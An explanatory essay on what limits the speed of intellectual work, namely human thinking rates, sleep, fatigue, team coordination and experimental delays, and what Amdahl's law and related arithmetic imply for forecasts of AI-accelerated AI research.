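# Biological limits on the speed of intellectual work, and how fast advanced AI could develop and act

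## What limits the speed of intellectual work

Intellectual work is work that produces an idea in usable form, such as a proof, a design, a drug candidate, or a piece of software. Its pace depends partly on how fast people think. Researchers also tire and need sleep, share what they know through speech and text, which are slow, and wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive, or computers to finish a run. These delays have drawn attention because machines now do a growing share of research, including the research that improves AI, and it isn't obvious which delays disappear when a machine does the work.

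Hardly anyone doubts that sleep, slow communication and scarce physical resources would slow down a team of very capable humans, though it is harder to say how much time the team would lose to each. People disagree about whether the same limits would hold back an AI at least as capable as that team.

The serial speed of a person or machine is how fast it completes steps that must be done in order. In parallel work, many workers divide up a task and do the parts at the same time. Adding workers can't always make up for a lack of serial speed. Nine people can read nine papers in the time one person reads one, but they can't check a proof nine times faster if each line depends on the line before.

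Compute is the hardware and processing time that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, at nearly all cognitive work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that such a machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

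### Three classes of limit

Three kinds of limits slow intellectual work. Serial speed, fatigue and sleep limit the individual worker. Groups lose time to communication, coordination and duplicated work. The work itself also imposes delays through experiments, materials and steps that take a fixed time no matter who performs them.

A rough thought experiment separates the limits of the worker, the group and the work itself. If each worker were replaced by a faster, tireless one with the same knowledge, the worker's limits would disappear. If everyone also instantly knew what everyone else had found, the group's limits would disappear too. Any remaining delay would come from the work itself.

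These limits overlap, though. A laboratory can run day and night by employing shifts, but the night shift then has to learn what the day shift did, so a limit on the individual worker becomes a limit on the group. An accurate simulation can replace an experiment, which avoids the wait but requires compute. For an AI, the same chips can run either the researchers or their experiments, so a shortage of compute can limit both.

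Older lists of obstacles fit easily into these classes. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from 2011, reproduces seven factors that might slow a self-improving AI, including investment, the gathering of empirical information, available hardware and the delay imposed by the speed of light, but not sleep or fatigue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, has the opposite emphasis. It includes freedom from fatigue and the sharing of memories between copies, but nothing that would make a cell culture grow faster. Of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues name, duplicated effort is a limit of the group, while scarce compute and long training runs, which can take three months or more, are limits of the work. The fourth is tasks that are hard to automate, which keep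 a human in the process, so all the limits of the worker still apply.

A thought experiment in Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* illustrates how the classes interact. It borrows from a cartoon a sealed room in which a year passes for every day outside. Researchers in the room get 365 times as much time but, Gwern argues, surprisingly little else. They age a year per visit. They can't order a missing part or send an email that would unblock them, and no outsider can warn them that they are pursuing the wrong approach. A human brain emulated on a computer at the same speed would suffer much less, because it wouldn't age, would stay connected to the outside world (though the connection would seem painfully slow to it), and could work on another task while it waited.

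### Amdahl's law

The basic arithmetic comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s some designers hoped to make computers faster by joining many processors together. Gene Amdahl of IBM objected in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that part of every job could not be divided among processors. He estimated that data housekeeping took up about 40% of the instructions in production runs, and this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Even if everything else took no time, the machine would run only five to seven times faster.

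As a formula: if a share p of a job's duration runs k times faster, and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

However large k becomes, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Take a research project that lasts ten months, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for an experiment. Let the thinking run 50 times faster. The nine months shrink to less than six days, the experiment still takes its month, and the project finishes about 8.5 times sooner. If the thinking took no time whatever, the gain would be a factor of 10. The result depends heavily on the share that thinking had to begin with:

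| Thinking as a share of the project | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 50× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 8.5× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 34× | 91× | 100× |

If thinking takes up half of a field's time, it makes little difference to the field's overall speed whether AI thinks 50 or 1,000 times faster than people. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation, because the work also depends on prototypes, physical tests, regulators and factories. On that guess, even a perfect AI would speed up the field by a factor of only about 1.4. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic.

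The slow share of the work could also speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives upper-bound estimates of about a 100-fold speedup for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physical ones, extrapolated from successes in specific and often optimised settings. If a project's time were split evenly between cognitive and physical work (an invented example), those speedups would make it 40 times faster, and physical work would then take up four-fifths of the shortened project.

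The same formula applies to people who supervise AI agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) replaces the sequential instructions with the part of a task that is new and so needs human judgement. Adding agents doesn't speed up that part. The paper credits Gustafson's law of 1988 with a way around this limit, which is to use the extra capacity to do more routine work in the same time, rather than the same work in less. That helps a firm with a backlog, but not someone waiting for one particular answer.

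How much Amdahl's law limits progress depends on what remains at the old speed. That was the central issue in an exchange over *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025. The scenario has AI multiplying the pace of AI research by 5, then 25, 250 and finally 2,000 as systems pass successive milestones. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that research consists of many different activities. If ten out of two hundred got no real help from AI, and those ten made up 1% of the workload, progress could not exceed 100 times its old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the later milestones already assume an AI that is far faster than the best humans and better at essentially every research task. No human task would then remain at human speed, and only compute could still get in the way. The post's author largely conceded the point about definitions,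 but doubted that speed and numbers would make up for poor judgement in the AIs that come before those milestones. Greenblatt's reply seems right about the speed of the researchers, but parts of the work itself could still be slow, and his reply can't show that those parts are a small share.

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic commissioned the report, according to Salvaggio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR had so far seen no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, reports that Anthropic staff informally put the gain in their own productivity at twelvefold.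 By Amdahl's formula, the twelvefold and twofold gains are consistent if AI was speeding up about 55% of the process. That percentage is only a rough illustration, because the twelvefold figure is self-reported and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Still, a gap between the two gains is to be expected. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up research work without directly adding chips or data, so doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling research speed.

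### What more workers add

Amdahl's law deals with faster workers, but adding more workers also has limits. A hundred researchers rarely get a hundred times as far as one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research to manufacturing to explain why. Doubling all the inputs to manufacturing at least doubles output, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces a second copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing.

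Economists commonly model research as speeding up by a factor of n^λ when there are n times as many researchers, where λ (lambda) is the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace, and at λ = 0, extra staff add nothing. At λ = 0.5, research goes ten times as fast with a hundred times the staff, and a hundred times as fast with ten thousand times the staff.

Estimates of λ vary a lot. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary AI companies of different sizes and speeds. Their assumptions imply an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000, so the first fivefold increase and the fiftyfold increase after it each multiply the pace of work by a little over 3. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI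 R&D* said 0.4 was about the lowest value he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Chan and colleagues average statistical fits for three areas of AI research and get 1.4, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. They warn that such fits use imperfect proxies for labour, such as counts of published authors, and a value above 1 is hard to reconcile with everyday experience of large projects.

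Trammell objects to the formula itself, because it implies that for any λ above zero, enough researchers can produce any speed. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. At any given moment, therefore, only so many researchers can usefully work on a problem, and raising that limit requires better tools.

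This is why making workers fifty times faster speeds up the work more than hiring fifty times as many. At λ = 0.5, the larger staff speeds it up by a factor of about 7. Faster workers finish all the thinking in a fiftieth of the time, including chains of steps that can't be shortened by dividing them among more people. Some problems consist almost entirely of such chains. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) collects examples, including certain simulations of physical systems, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

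### What never resting is worth

The most visible difference between a human researcher and a machine is that the machine works without breaks. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicts that most of the "staff" of the leading AI laboratories will soon neither sleep nor eat.

A machine that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times the standard 40. Eight hours of sleep a night leave a person 112 waking hours, so going without sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.5, and working through every waking hour accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. If the person also takes six weeks of holiday a year, the total rises to about 4.8. These ratios understate the machine's advantage, because people get less done in an hour when they are tired.

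The forecasts contain much larger numbers. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people, and say that round-the-clock operation contributes a factor of 3. That corresponds to a human who works 56 hours a week, which may be fair for the industry. The remaining factor of about 17 has to come mainly from faster thinking and better coordination. *AI 2027* describes a 250-fold gain, of which a factor of about 60 remains unexplained if round-the-clock operation contributes 4.2.

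Working without stopping speeds up thinking by a factor of 4.2, but it speeds up the whole project by less. If thinking takes 90% of the time and nothing else changes, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of about 3.2, because the experiment was already running at night and goes no faster.

### The main positions

People who disagree about the pace of advanced AI mostly accept this arithmetic, but they differ over how much of today's research time is due to each class of limit and how much work a capable AI could move out of the slow share.

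On one view, the limits are mostly biological and don't apply to machines. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. It adds that even a strong lead in one or two of these respects might be decisive.

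Others attribute the limits mostly to the work itself, so the limits would remain whether humans or AI did the thinking. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) supposes that reasoning becomes abundant and concludes that the choice of problems, physical evidence, validation and trust would then be the tighter constraints. Mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science are exceptions because the whole cycle of search and checking can run on a computer.

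A third position is that machines avoid some limits but face new ones. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than humans, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But he expects there to be so many of them that coordination could become the limit again at a higher level. Sandberg (2018) observes that computation is far from its physical speed limits, whereas communication and sensing have reached theirs.

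Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects both extremes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he assumes AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed but still has to wait for cells, animals, hardware and people. He thinks many of these limits, unlike physical laws, are fixed only in the short run. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes a live animal, or help to reform clinical trials.

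## Laboratory measurements of how fast one person can think, communicate and keep working

The limits of the individual worker are the easiest of the three classes to measure, because an experimenter can give one person a task and time it. Psychologists began to do this systematically in the early 1950s, when they borrowed the bit from Claude Shannon's new theory of information. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, a choice among four takes two, and a choice among eight takes three. A person's information throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which they turn input into chosen output.

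### How Zheng and Meister reach ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gathered such measurements from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. The two Caltech neuroscientists ran no new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng didn't believe the number at first and went through the literature to check it.

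Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so one might credit each keystroke with five or six bits, but English is very predictable, and most readers can finish a word that breaks off after "lett". Shannon estimated in 1951 that each further character of English carries only about one bit for someone who has read what came before. With five characters to a word, the sum is

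2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they type random characters. The figure of one bit per character is rough. Shannon's bounds ran from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which would put the typist somewhere between 6 and 13 bits per second. A speed of 120 words a minute is also fast. In 2018, Dhakal and colleagues published keystroke records from 168,000 volunteers, who averaged about 52 words a minute, so an ordinary typist manages four or five bits per second.

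The sum ignores how hard the typist hits each key, and it also ignores yawns. Zheng and Meister define the information rate as

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term removes variation that makes no difference to the task. For a perfect performance it is zero.

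Two of their other examples come from competitions. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, about 2⁶⁵, so studying it means absorbing about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. In Speed Cards, contestants memorise the order of a shuffled deck and recall it several minutes later. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits per second.

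Their full list is more scattered than the headline number suggests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
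| Recognising an object in half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The second row goes back to a 1952 experiment by William Hick, in which one of two to ten lamps flashed and subjects pressed the matching key. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts that reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so people gained information at a constant rate whether the choice was easy or hard. At 5 bits per second, each doubling of the number of options adds about a fifth of a second to the reaction time.

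Zheng and Meister compare the slow output with what the senses take in. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. By these numbers, the brain uses one bit in a hundred million, and Zheng and Meister know of no good explanation for this. One neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits per second, so the limits of single neurons don't explain the slow output.

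Part of the gap arises because the senses process information in parallel, while people apparently think about only one thing at a time. People who face two tasks at once delay the second. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, even though following them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second, but he calls their inability to do so a deep mystery. For intellectual work, this limit may matter more than the exact bit rate, because a single researcher can't think through several parts of a problem at the same time.

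### What the figure leaves out

In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister points out that perception runs at about the same rate as movement, which is his answer to the suspicion that a typist's mind is fast and only the fingers are slow. The best evidence is the speedcuber, who hardly has to move while studying the cube, yet takes in information no faster than a typist puts it out. Short-term memory may still set the pace in that task, but Speed Cards contestants are no slower, even though they have to hold the order for five minutes rather than a few seconds.

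One estimate of the information rate of speech is four times the typist's rate, but part of the difference comes from how the information was measured. Coupé and colleagues (2019) recorded people reading texts aloud in 17 languages and multiplied syllables per second by information per syllable. People spoke faster in languages with less informative syllables, so the product stayed near 39 bits per second across languages. But Coupé and colleagues judged how predictable each syllable was from only the syllable before it, while Shannon's one bit per character assumes a reader who uses a long stretch of earlier text. At one bit per character, a lecture at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys only 13 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is lower than 39.

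Other critics object that chosen output is a small part of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep a person standing, walking or recovering from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Paradromics, which has a stake in the matter because it makes brain implants, offers a similar calculation. It finds that describing posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 groups of joints can each be in ten positions and are sampled ten times a second.

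The Paradromics sum gives an upper bound rather than a measurement, because it treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier, and real joints aren't. Sauerbrei's point is sound, but it barely weakens the claim that matters here. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions, and they apply the figure of 10 bits per second only to the inner brain. Intellectual work such as checking a proof depends on the inner brain. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

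The rate of sensory input is much less certain than the slower rate of thought. *The restless brain* puts the flow out of the eyes at about 10⁶ bits per second, while Zheng and Meister allow up to 10⁸. Using the lower figure gives a ratio of sensory input to thought of a hundred thousand instead of a hundred million. Estimates for thought are within a factor of ten or so of each other. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) gives 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that directs attention and decisions, and *The restless brain* cites 100 or less for conscious awareness.

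### Reading and writing

Reading is the main way a researcher takes in other people's work. Zheng and Meister derive its speed from eye movements. The eye rests for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and covers seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 characters a second, or 340 to 540 words a minute at five characters a word. Most people read more slowly than that. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, which is about 20 characters, or 20 bits, per second. Speed readers can triple the usual rate to about 700 words a minute, but they understand less of what they read.

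At these rates, a 10,000-word paper takes 42 minutes to read. A fast typist needs 83 minutes to copy it, and an average one more than three hours. Since the research behind such a paper usually takes months, typing speed accounts for almost none of the time needed to produce it. Reading speed is a more serious limit. Someone who did nothing but read for eight hours a day would finish eleven such papers, and in a busy field more than that may appear daily. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would end up with less than four gigabytes.

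Bit rates also understate how much two people communicate when they know the same things. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, observes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, because the words only have to refer to what both already know. Two specialists can settle in a minute something an outsider would need a week to follow, even at the same bit rate.

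### Whether a brain implant would help

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he believed that people think much faster than they can communicate. In 2018 he said that communicating through your fingers is "just too slow." Zheng and Meister call this belief the Musk illusion. They argue that because people could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, people feel as if they could do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

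Brain implants have so far mainly served people with paralysis, and they are improving quickly. In 2021 Willett and colleagues decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. In 2023 the same research group decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, and Metzger and colleagues reached 78 with another patient. Counting one bit per character, as for typing, these speeds are about 5 and 6.5 bits per second. Card and colleagues (2024) decoded speech more slowly, at about 32 words a minute, but with 97.5% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. For moving a cursor, Neuralink reported 8 bits per second from its first user in 2024, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Devices worn outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested a headband that reads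 electrical signals from the forehead and measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 to 6 for a mouse.

None of these implants is faster than healthy speech, which reaches 160 words a minute without effort, so they can't show whether a limit lies just above that speed. A fair test would need an implant that lets someone compose new sentences, rather than copy given ones, much faster than people talk.

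The indirect evidence supports Zheng and Meister. On the input side, people already have a fast connection to the brain in the optic nerve, which Zheng and Meister estimate can carry up to 100 megabits per second. Yet reading stays near 20 bits per second, and speed readers who go faster lose comprehension. Another connection to the brain would presumably face the same limit. On the output side, Jiang distinguishes between the number of electrodes, the number of brain states a computer can tell apart, and what a person has chosen to say. More electrodes reduce errors, and prediction can spare the user some choices. But an implant may also pick up words that the user is only considering or reading silently, so the user still has to select and confirm, which takes time.

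Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister in one respect, because every existing measurement comes from people using a natural body, and a faster inner stream of plans or meanings may exist unmeasured. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit, but added that nobody knows why it exists. Even a perfect writing implant would save its user only those 83 minutes per paper.

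### Sleep

People can't keep up even these rates around the clock. *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on shortened sleep. The researchers randomly assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three nights without sleep. Participants took tests of attention, working memory and mental arithmetic every two hours while awake. In the attention test, they pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, and the researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

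Lapses stayed roughly level in the eight-hour group but increased day after day in the other two, with no sign of levelling off. By the end, the six-hour group did about as badly as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two. People in these two groups mostly failed to notice the decline, and their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then hardly changed while their performance kept getting worse.

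How much sleep loss slows research depends on which abilities it impairs. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation, covering 147 cognitive tests. Sleep deprivation had a large effect on lapses of simple attention, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The accuracy of reasoning fell by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from no effect. A tired scientist may therefore still solve a well-posed problem but overlook an odd reading on an instrument. However, reasoning tests are short and varied, which helps people stay alert, so they may understate how much reasoning suffers during a long, repetitive day of data analysis.

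Sleep may also help people solve problems. Wagner and colleagues (2004) gave people a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut. After an eight-hour break, 59% of those who had slept found the shortcut, against 23% of those who had stayed awake. *Incubation, not sleep, aids problem-solving* (Brodt and colleagues, 2018) reported a different result: a break helped whether or not people slept through it. If either effect is real, part of a researcher's time off contributes to their work, and eliminating sleep would gain less than the number of extra hours suggests.

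### Fatigue and long hours

Mental effort wears people down within a single day. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler et al., 2022), about 40 people did computer tasks for over six hours. One group did a hard version that taxed memory and attention, and the other did an easy version. At intervals, participants chose between rewards, such as a small sum now or a larger one later. As the day went on, the hard-task group increasingly favoured rewards that came quickly and required little effort. Brain scans of that group also showed more glutamate, a signalling chemical, in the part of the prefrontal cortex that such tasks engage.

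Wiehler and colleagues suggest that the build-up makes further mental control harder, so tired people tend to avoid it. The scans show only that the two changes occurred together. The choices were about money, so the experiment didn't measure how many good ideas a researcher loses by late afternoon, though a drift towards quick and easy options would be harmful when choosing what to work on next.

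The most useful data on output over whole weeks come from factories. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2015) analyzed records that British investigators kept in munitions plants during the First World War. Most of the workers were women, and the investigators could count what each of them made. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, after which each extra hour added less. Workers who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. Weeks without a free Sunday were even less productive.

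If researchers followed the same curve, working more than about 56 hours a week would add little to their output, and a machine that never stops would work at least three times as many useful hours. But shaping shells is repetitive physical labour. Researchers can keep thinking about a problem after they leave the office, which would flatten the curve, but a mistake they make in an analysis when tired can waste weeks of work, which would make it steeper. No one has comparable records for scientists, mainly because there is no agreed way to measure their hourly output.

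### Whether exceptional people escape

Some people seem to need less sleep by nature. Ying He and colleagues (2009) found a rare variant of the gene DEC2 in a mother and daughter who slept about 6.25 hours a night, while relatives without it slept about 8.06. Researchers have since linked variants in several other genes, including ADRB1 and NPSR1, to short sleep in other families, and some of these variants also made mice sleep less. Weedon and colleagues (2022) weakened the evidence somewhat when they looked for the reported variants in nearly 192,000 people from the general population and found that carriers didn't sleep unusually little. The families in the earlier studies may have slept less for other reasons they shared. Natural short sleepers' reports that they feel fine aren't enough to show that they need less sleep, since Van Dongen's six-hour group thought much the same about themselves.

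Memory champions are faster, but only at what they practise. The Speed Cards record of 18 bits per second is less than twice the typical value, and record holders reach that speed by imagining the cards placed along a walk. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student of ordinary ability for about 230 hours, which raised the number of digits he could repeat after one hearing from 7 to 79. When they switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. Fast mental calculators seem similar. Arthur Jensen (1990) tested Shakuntala Devi, who was famous for multiplying huge numbers in her head, and found that her reaction times on simple tasks were unremarkable. She was apparently fast because she had learned better ways of handling numbers, not because she had a faster brain.

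By a rough estimate, a team of such people could do about 1.35 times as much thinking per day. Suppose everyone on it sleeps 1.8 hours less than normal, as the DEC2 carriers did, and spends that time on research at full efficiency. An eight-hour day becomes 9.8 hours, a gain of 23%. Suppose also that they take in information 1.8 times faster than other people, like the card champion, and that reading and memorising make up a fifth of their thinking time. By Amdahl's law, that adds another 10%. Faster mental arithmetic would add nothing, because computers already do the arithmetic. A ten-month project with one month of unavoidable waiting would then take a little under eight months. Both assumptions are generous, and people who sleep normally can also work five 9.8-hour days a week.

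The sum covers only speed and stamina, and people differ far more in what they discover than in how fast they react or how long they sleep. Laboratory tasks can't capture that difference, because the experimenter needs to know the right answer in advance. A typist can copy in an hour or two a manuscript that may have taken a year to write, and the typist and the author produce the same number of bits. The author spent the extra time on a long series of mental steps, many of them mistaken, and no experiment has counted how many such steps an original result requires.

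## Studies of research teams: what more people, and better people, can speed up

A team can put more hours into a problem than any one person, but its members have to spend some of those hours learning what the others know, agreeing on who does what, and fitting their results together.

### Why a bigger team isn't proportionally faster

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew on it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of communication links is

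n(n − 1)/2.

A team of ten has 45 pairs of people and a team of a hundred has 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times as many pairs. If each pair needed to talk for half an hour a week (an invented figure), each person would spend 4.5 hours a week talking on the team of ten. On the team of a hundred, it would be 49.5 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

Large organisations cope because most pairs of people in them never talk. If the hundred people form ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders coordinate between groups, the number of links falls to 495. But then a finding has to pass through two leaders to reach someone in another group, and either may leave out an important detail.

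New people also need training. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job that should take twelve person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, leaving two to do the planned work. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do seven person-months of work, and they still miss the deadline.

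Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In the example, the new people still save some time, since the job would take five months without them and about 4.4 with them. Hiring them would delay the project only if dividing the job among five people and testing how the parts fit together adds another three person-months. Brooks thought this extra work was large, but he admitted that his law was an oversimplification. It is based on a manager's experience, not on an experiment.

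Teams also lose time when people duplicate work or when a task can't be divided. For instance, a programmer looking for an error chooses each test based on the result of the last one, so a second programmer may not help much.

Better people can do the same work in a smaller team, which needs less coordination. In 1968 Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported that the best of a small group of experienced programmers were roughly ten times as productive as the worst. Lutz Prechelt later showed that the most quoted ratio from their data, 28 to 1, was wrong, but large differences remained. If one excellent programmer could replace five ordinary ones, ten could replace fifty, and the team would have 45 links between pairs of people instead of 1,225.

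Brooks estimated how long a small team of exceptional programmers would have needed to build OS/360, which had taken about 5,000 person-years. He imagined ten people, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and generously assumed that reduced communication would make them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years, and by then few customers would have wanted the product. A small team of exceptional people can therefore finish later than a large ordinary team, even if it is far more productive per person.

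### What large and small teams produce

The best-known study of team size in science measures what kind of work teams do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and *Nature* published a later version in 2019. They used a disruption index,

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R),

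where N_F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means that later authors cite it together with that work.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Part of the difference arises because large teams do different kinds of science, such as massive experiments, but about two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for their content.

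In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They point out that large teams cite more references. A paper's disruption score falls when later authors cite it together with one of its references, so a longer reference list tends to lower the score whether or not the paper was disruptive. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had equally long lists, disruption increased with team size. Large teams also score higher on a new index they proposed, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results.

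Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They show that, in the new index, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score. Most reference lists contain many obscure papers, so the average drifts upwards. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classes as developing existing work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references, teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work.

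That is a good argument against the new index, but it doesn't apply to Huang and Xie's deletion test, which used the old one. The comparison of papers with equal reference lists covers only the developmental end of the scale, and large teams could produce both more strongly developmental papers and more disruptive ones. The question is open for now.

This matters less for the speed of research than it might seem, because neither index records how long a team worked on a paper. A large team that develops an existing idea may do so in half the time a small one would need. Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring time when they report the delay before a paper gets noticed, which was longer for small teams, but that delay is the time readers took after the work was published.

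### Longer training and harder problems

Researchers have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs that this takes longer than it used to. He used American patents granted from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The age at first invention rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields.

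Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, inventors study longer and specialise more, and that specialists need each other. In his example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so the project needed Federico Faggin. Teams also tend to be larger in fields where patents build on a larger number of earlier patents. However, the data on inventors' ages at first patent come from a non-random sample, and a first patent is an imperfect sign that someone has finished learning.

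Longer training delays a researcher's first contribution, but it doesn't slow a project whose members are already trained. It limits speed when a project needs a skill that nobody on the team has, or when a field suddenly needs many more people.

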